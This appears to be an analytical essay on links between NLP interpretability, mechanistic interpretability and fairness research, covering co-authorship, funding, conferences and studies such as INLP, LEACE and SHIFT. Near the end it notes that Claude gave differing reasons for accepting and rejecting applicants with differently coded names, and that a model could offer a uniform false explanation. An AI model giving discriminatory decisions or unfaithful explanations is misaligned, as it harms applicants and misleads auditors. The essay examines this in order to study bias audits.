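Researchers can influence one another without writing together. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured this influence in NLP. They collected 185,384 papers, consisting of those from the field's two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them. Most citations of interpretability and analysis papers came from papers on other subjects.

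They also surveyed 138 people, most of whom did not work on interpretability. Of the respondents, 72% considered interpretability and analysis very important for research on bias, the highest share for any of the five areas of NLP they were asked about. Reasoning came second, with 63%.

This is good evidence that NLP researchers who study bias value work of this kind, but the category covers any paper that aims to explain how NLP systems behave, including papers that never examine a model's activations. Influential examples include datasets of stereotyped sentences such as CrowS-Pairs, which many papers on reducing bias cite. Mosbach and colleagues count such a citation as influence from interpretability and analysis, though it may just be one bias researcher using another's test.

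Influential papers in the category were also cited more often as background than for their methods. The survey went out through NLP mailing lists, social media and the researchers' own networks. Respondents included David Bau, Mueller, David Chanin and Tomasz Limisiewicz, who have all studied or used bias inside models. We can't learn from the survey what fairness researchers outside NLP think.

### The people behind the bias studies

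The papers give more direct evidence. The table lists some of the main studies, who supported them, and what else their authors have written together.

| Study | Authors' fields | Where it appeared | Support | Other joint work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, by Ravfogel and colleagues | NLP | ACL, 2020 | European Research Council | Several of the authors: amnesic probing and R-LACE |
| Vig and colleagues, gender bias in GPT-2 | Mainly NLP | NeurIPS, 2020 | Siebel Fellowship; a Harvard initiative on mind, brain and behaviour | Belinkov, Gehrmann and Shieber: verb agreement |
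| *LEACE* | NLP and open-source machine learning | NeurIPS, 2023 | Bloomberg fellowship; computing from CoreWeave | Ravfogel and Cotterell: R-LACE |
| Chen and colleagues, chatbot dashboard | Interpretability and interface design | Preprint, 2024 | Sources including OpenAI and Open Philanthropy | Four of the authors: making models more truthful |
| Marks and colleagues, SHIFT | Both interpretability communities | ICLR, 2025 | Open Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation, the Israel Science Foundation and others | Belinkov and Bau: factual knowledge; Marks and Rager: SAE benchmark |
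| Karvonen and Marks, hiring | Mechanistic interpretability | Preprint, 2025 | Open Philanthropy; computing from Lambda | SAE benchmark |

NeurIPS and ICLR are general machine learning conferences, but Bias in Bios, the dataset that several of these studies use, came from a fairness conference, then called FAT* and now FAccT. Its nine creators wrote a second paper on bias together in 2019, with one new colleague. None of them is an author of the INLP, R-LACE, LEACE or SHIFT papers, which all test their methods on the dataset.

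Within NLP, however, bias research and interpretability overlap much more, and some researchers belong to both fields. Ryan Cotterell had co-written papers on gender bias in language representations before he worked on R-LACE. His co-authors on those papers included Hila Gonen, who helped develop INLP, and Kai-Wei Chang, who had worked on the 2016 method for debiasing word embeddings.

Some researchers moved between fairness and interpretability. Tolga Bolukbasi, the first author of the 2016 paper, later led a study of how researchers can misread what a neuron in BERT represents. Two co-authors of that study, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, went on to help build the chatbot dashboard.

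Belinkov is the clearest example of a researcher who has worked on both subjects for years. After the GPT-2 study, Belinkov worked with Hadas Orgad and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant on measuring gender bias. That collaboration is especially relevant because it joined Goldfarb-Tarrant, a specialist in measuring bias, with specialists in probing. Belinkov then wrote two papers with Shadi Iskander and Kira Radinsky on removing sensitive attributes and reducing social bias. Belinkov also co-wrote the SHIFT paper, and Karvonen and Marks thank Belinkov for comments on their hiring study.

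Ravfogel also worked on a series of concept erasure methods, from INLP through R-LACE to *LEACE*. Nora Belrose, who led the work on *LEACE*, then helped develop the editing method that Karvonen and Marks used on hiring decisions. This line of work began with NLP researchers and reached the mechanistic interpretability community partly through the people who did it.

Bau and Mueller, who both worked on SHIFT, later studied bias with new collaborators. Bau and another member of the same laboratory worked with health researchers at Northeastern University on the study of invented patients. Two of those researchers, Hiba Ahsan and Wallace, then worked without Bau, using sparse autoencoders to study race in hospital notes. Their continued use of interpretability is a stronger sign of lasting contact between the two fields than another paper by the same team would have been.

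Mueller moved to Boston University and worked with Shan on separating stereotypes from the recognition of demographic groups. Shan and Mueller write that earlier research had examined either a model's outputs or its internals in isolation. They cite an earlier paper by Shan as an example of work on outputs and one by Mueller as an example of work on internals. Their joint paper therefore combined two kinds of expertise, though it is a single study so far.

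The links between these cases depend heavily on a few people, most of whom specialise in interpretability. If Belinkov, Bau, Mueller, Marks and Ravfogel had stopped working on bias, few of those links would remain. Some cases are connected through more than one person, so the links are slightly less fragile than that suggests. For example, Sebastian Gehrmann worked with both Vig and Mueller, as did Belinkov.

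### Conferences, money and standards of evidence

Separate conferences make researchers less likely to meet by chance. NLP interpretability has ACL and BlackboxNLP, while the mechanistic community prefers machine learning conferences and its own workshops. An ACL rule on preprints also discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting there until ACL dropped it in 2024. Fairness researchers have FAccT and a conference on AI, ethics and society. FAccT has published work on explanations, including a 2024 survey of whether explainable AI makes systems fairer, but none of the methods in the table first appeared there.

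Newer organisations, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, try to bring these groups together. Roytburg and Miller, who wrote their study for the association, point out that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Funding has moved interpretability towards safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement in which many donors prioritise preventing human extinction, have given millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability. A training programme backed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative became one of the main ways into the field for people from outside machine learning. Open Philanthropy also gave Belinkov and Bau a joint alignment grant. The grant supported a partnership between interpretability researchers in Israel and the United States, but fairness was not its stated purpose.

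Some safety money has gone to work on discrimination, though. Open Philanthropy supported both the chatbot dashboard and the hiring study. Funding may have had more influence on how researchers explained their choice of problem. Marks and colleagues introduced their test on professors and nurses partly as a model of a problem in AI safety. The INLP paper, which had European public funding, presented its test on biographies as a way of making classifiers fairer. There are too few cases to separate the effect of money from what the researchers already cared about.

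The fields also accept different kinds of evidence. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to attribute failures to badly specified objectives and look for them with adversarial tests, while ethics researchers trace failures to institutions and past inequality and audit systems together with their social setting. A demographic direction in a model's activations fits easily into the first approach. In the second, it is at most part of the explanation, because it can't show why the training data contained so few female surgeons or what an employer did with the predictions.

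Fairness researchers may also have good reason to be cautious about interpretability methods. When Mosbach and colleagues asked what interpretability research lacked, a quarter of the answers mentioned an overall understanding and 10% mentioned agreed, reliable methods. Others wanted more practical results, studies with users and contact with experts in other fields. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its contribution to progress in NLP lower than other respondents did. An auditor who must defend a finding in court would be taking a risk by relying on a technique when specialists in it still disagree about how to test it.

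### Borrowing or working together

Both sides have objections to working more closely together. Critics of AI safety argue that work on speculative dangers takes talent, money and attention away from people AI systems are harming now. Some engineers on the other side complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to guide changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller call these the distraction and scoping arguments and suggest that they underlie the gap between the two communities.

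Neither argument fits research on demographic bias very well. The distraction argument has some force when researchers use gender only as a convenient test for a safety method, but much less when alignment funding pays for a study of hiring. The scoping argument is weaker still, because fairness researchers have long had exact criteria, such as equal opportunity and the TPR gap. Engineers can test a model against these without first agreeing on a full theory of justice.

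The case for joint work starts from the fact that fair outputs do not guarantee a fair process. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes algorithmic fairness and explainable AI as "two largely independent research fields" and proposes a condition that draws on both:

P(E | X = x, A = a) = P(E | X = x, A = b)

Here E is the explanation for a decision, X is the facts relevant to the task, and A is the protected attribute. Two equally qualified applicants from different groups should receive the same explanation, or the same mix of explanations if these vary by chance. The different reasons Claude gave for accepting "Tamika Williams" and rejecting "Todd Baker" look like a violation. But a model could satisfy this condition by giving both applicants the same false explanation. Detecting that requires evidence from inside the model, which interpretability researchers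 could help provide.

Roytburg and Miller suggest using mechanistic interpretability in the audits that ethics researchers already call for. They also want benchmarks that test both resistance to misuse and fairness between groups. Their most demanding proposal is conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. Such a rule could create useful partnerships, but it could also produce co-authors in name only.

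Researchers may not need to collaborate if they can borrow each other's data and code, and work would move more slowly if everyone had to find a partner before using a dataset. Karvonen and Marks took their scenarios and resumes from earlier studies, and Ahsan and colleagues reused the profession sentences from the GPT-2 study. Neither team needed a new partnership, because the data and code were public. Roytburg and Miller accept that counting co-authorships misses this kind of exchange.

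However, borrowing works well only if people keep reading the literature they borrow from. Belinkov complained in 2023 about missing precedents, and Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the earlier work included better baselines. Similarly, many papers still cite INLP without mentioning the methods that corrected its faults. A co-author who knows the other field can point out such omissions before publication.

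Collaborators may also change a study's goal. Vig and colleagues treated equal odds of "he" and "she" as ideal for every profession, while the health researchers who worked with Bau judged the model against real patient populations.
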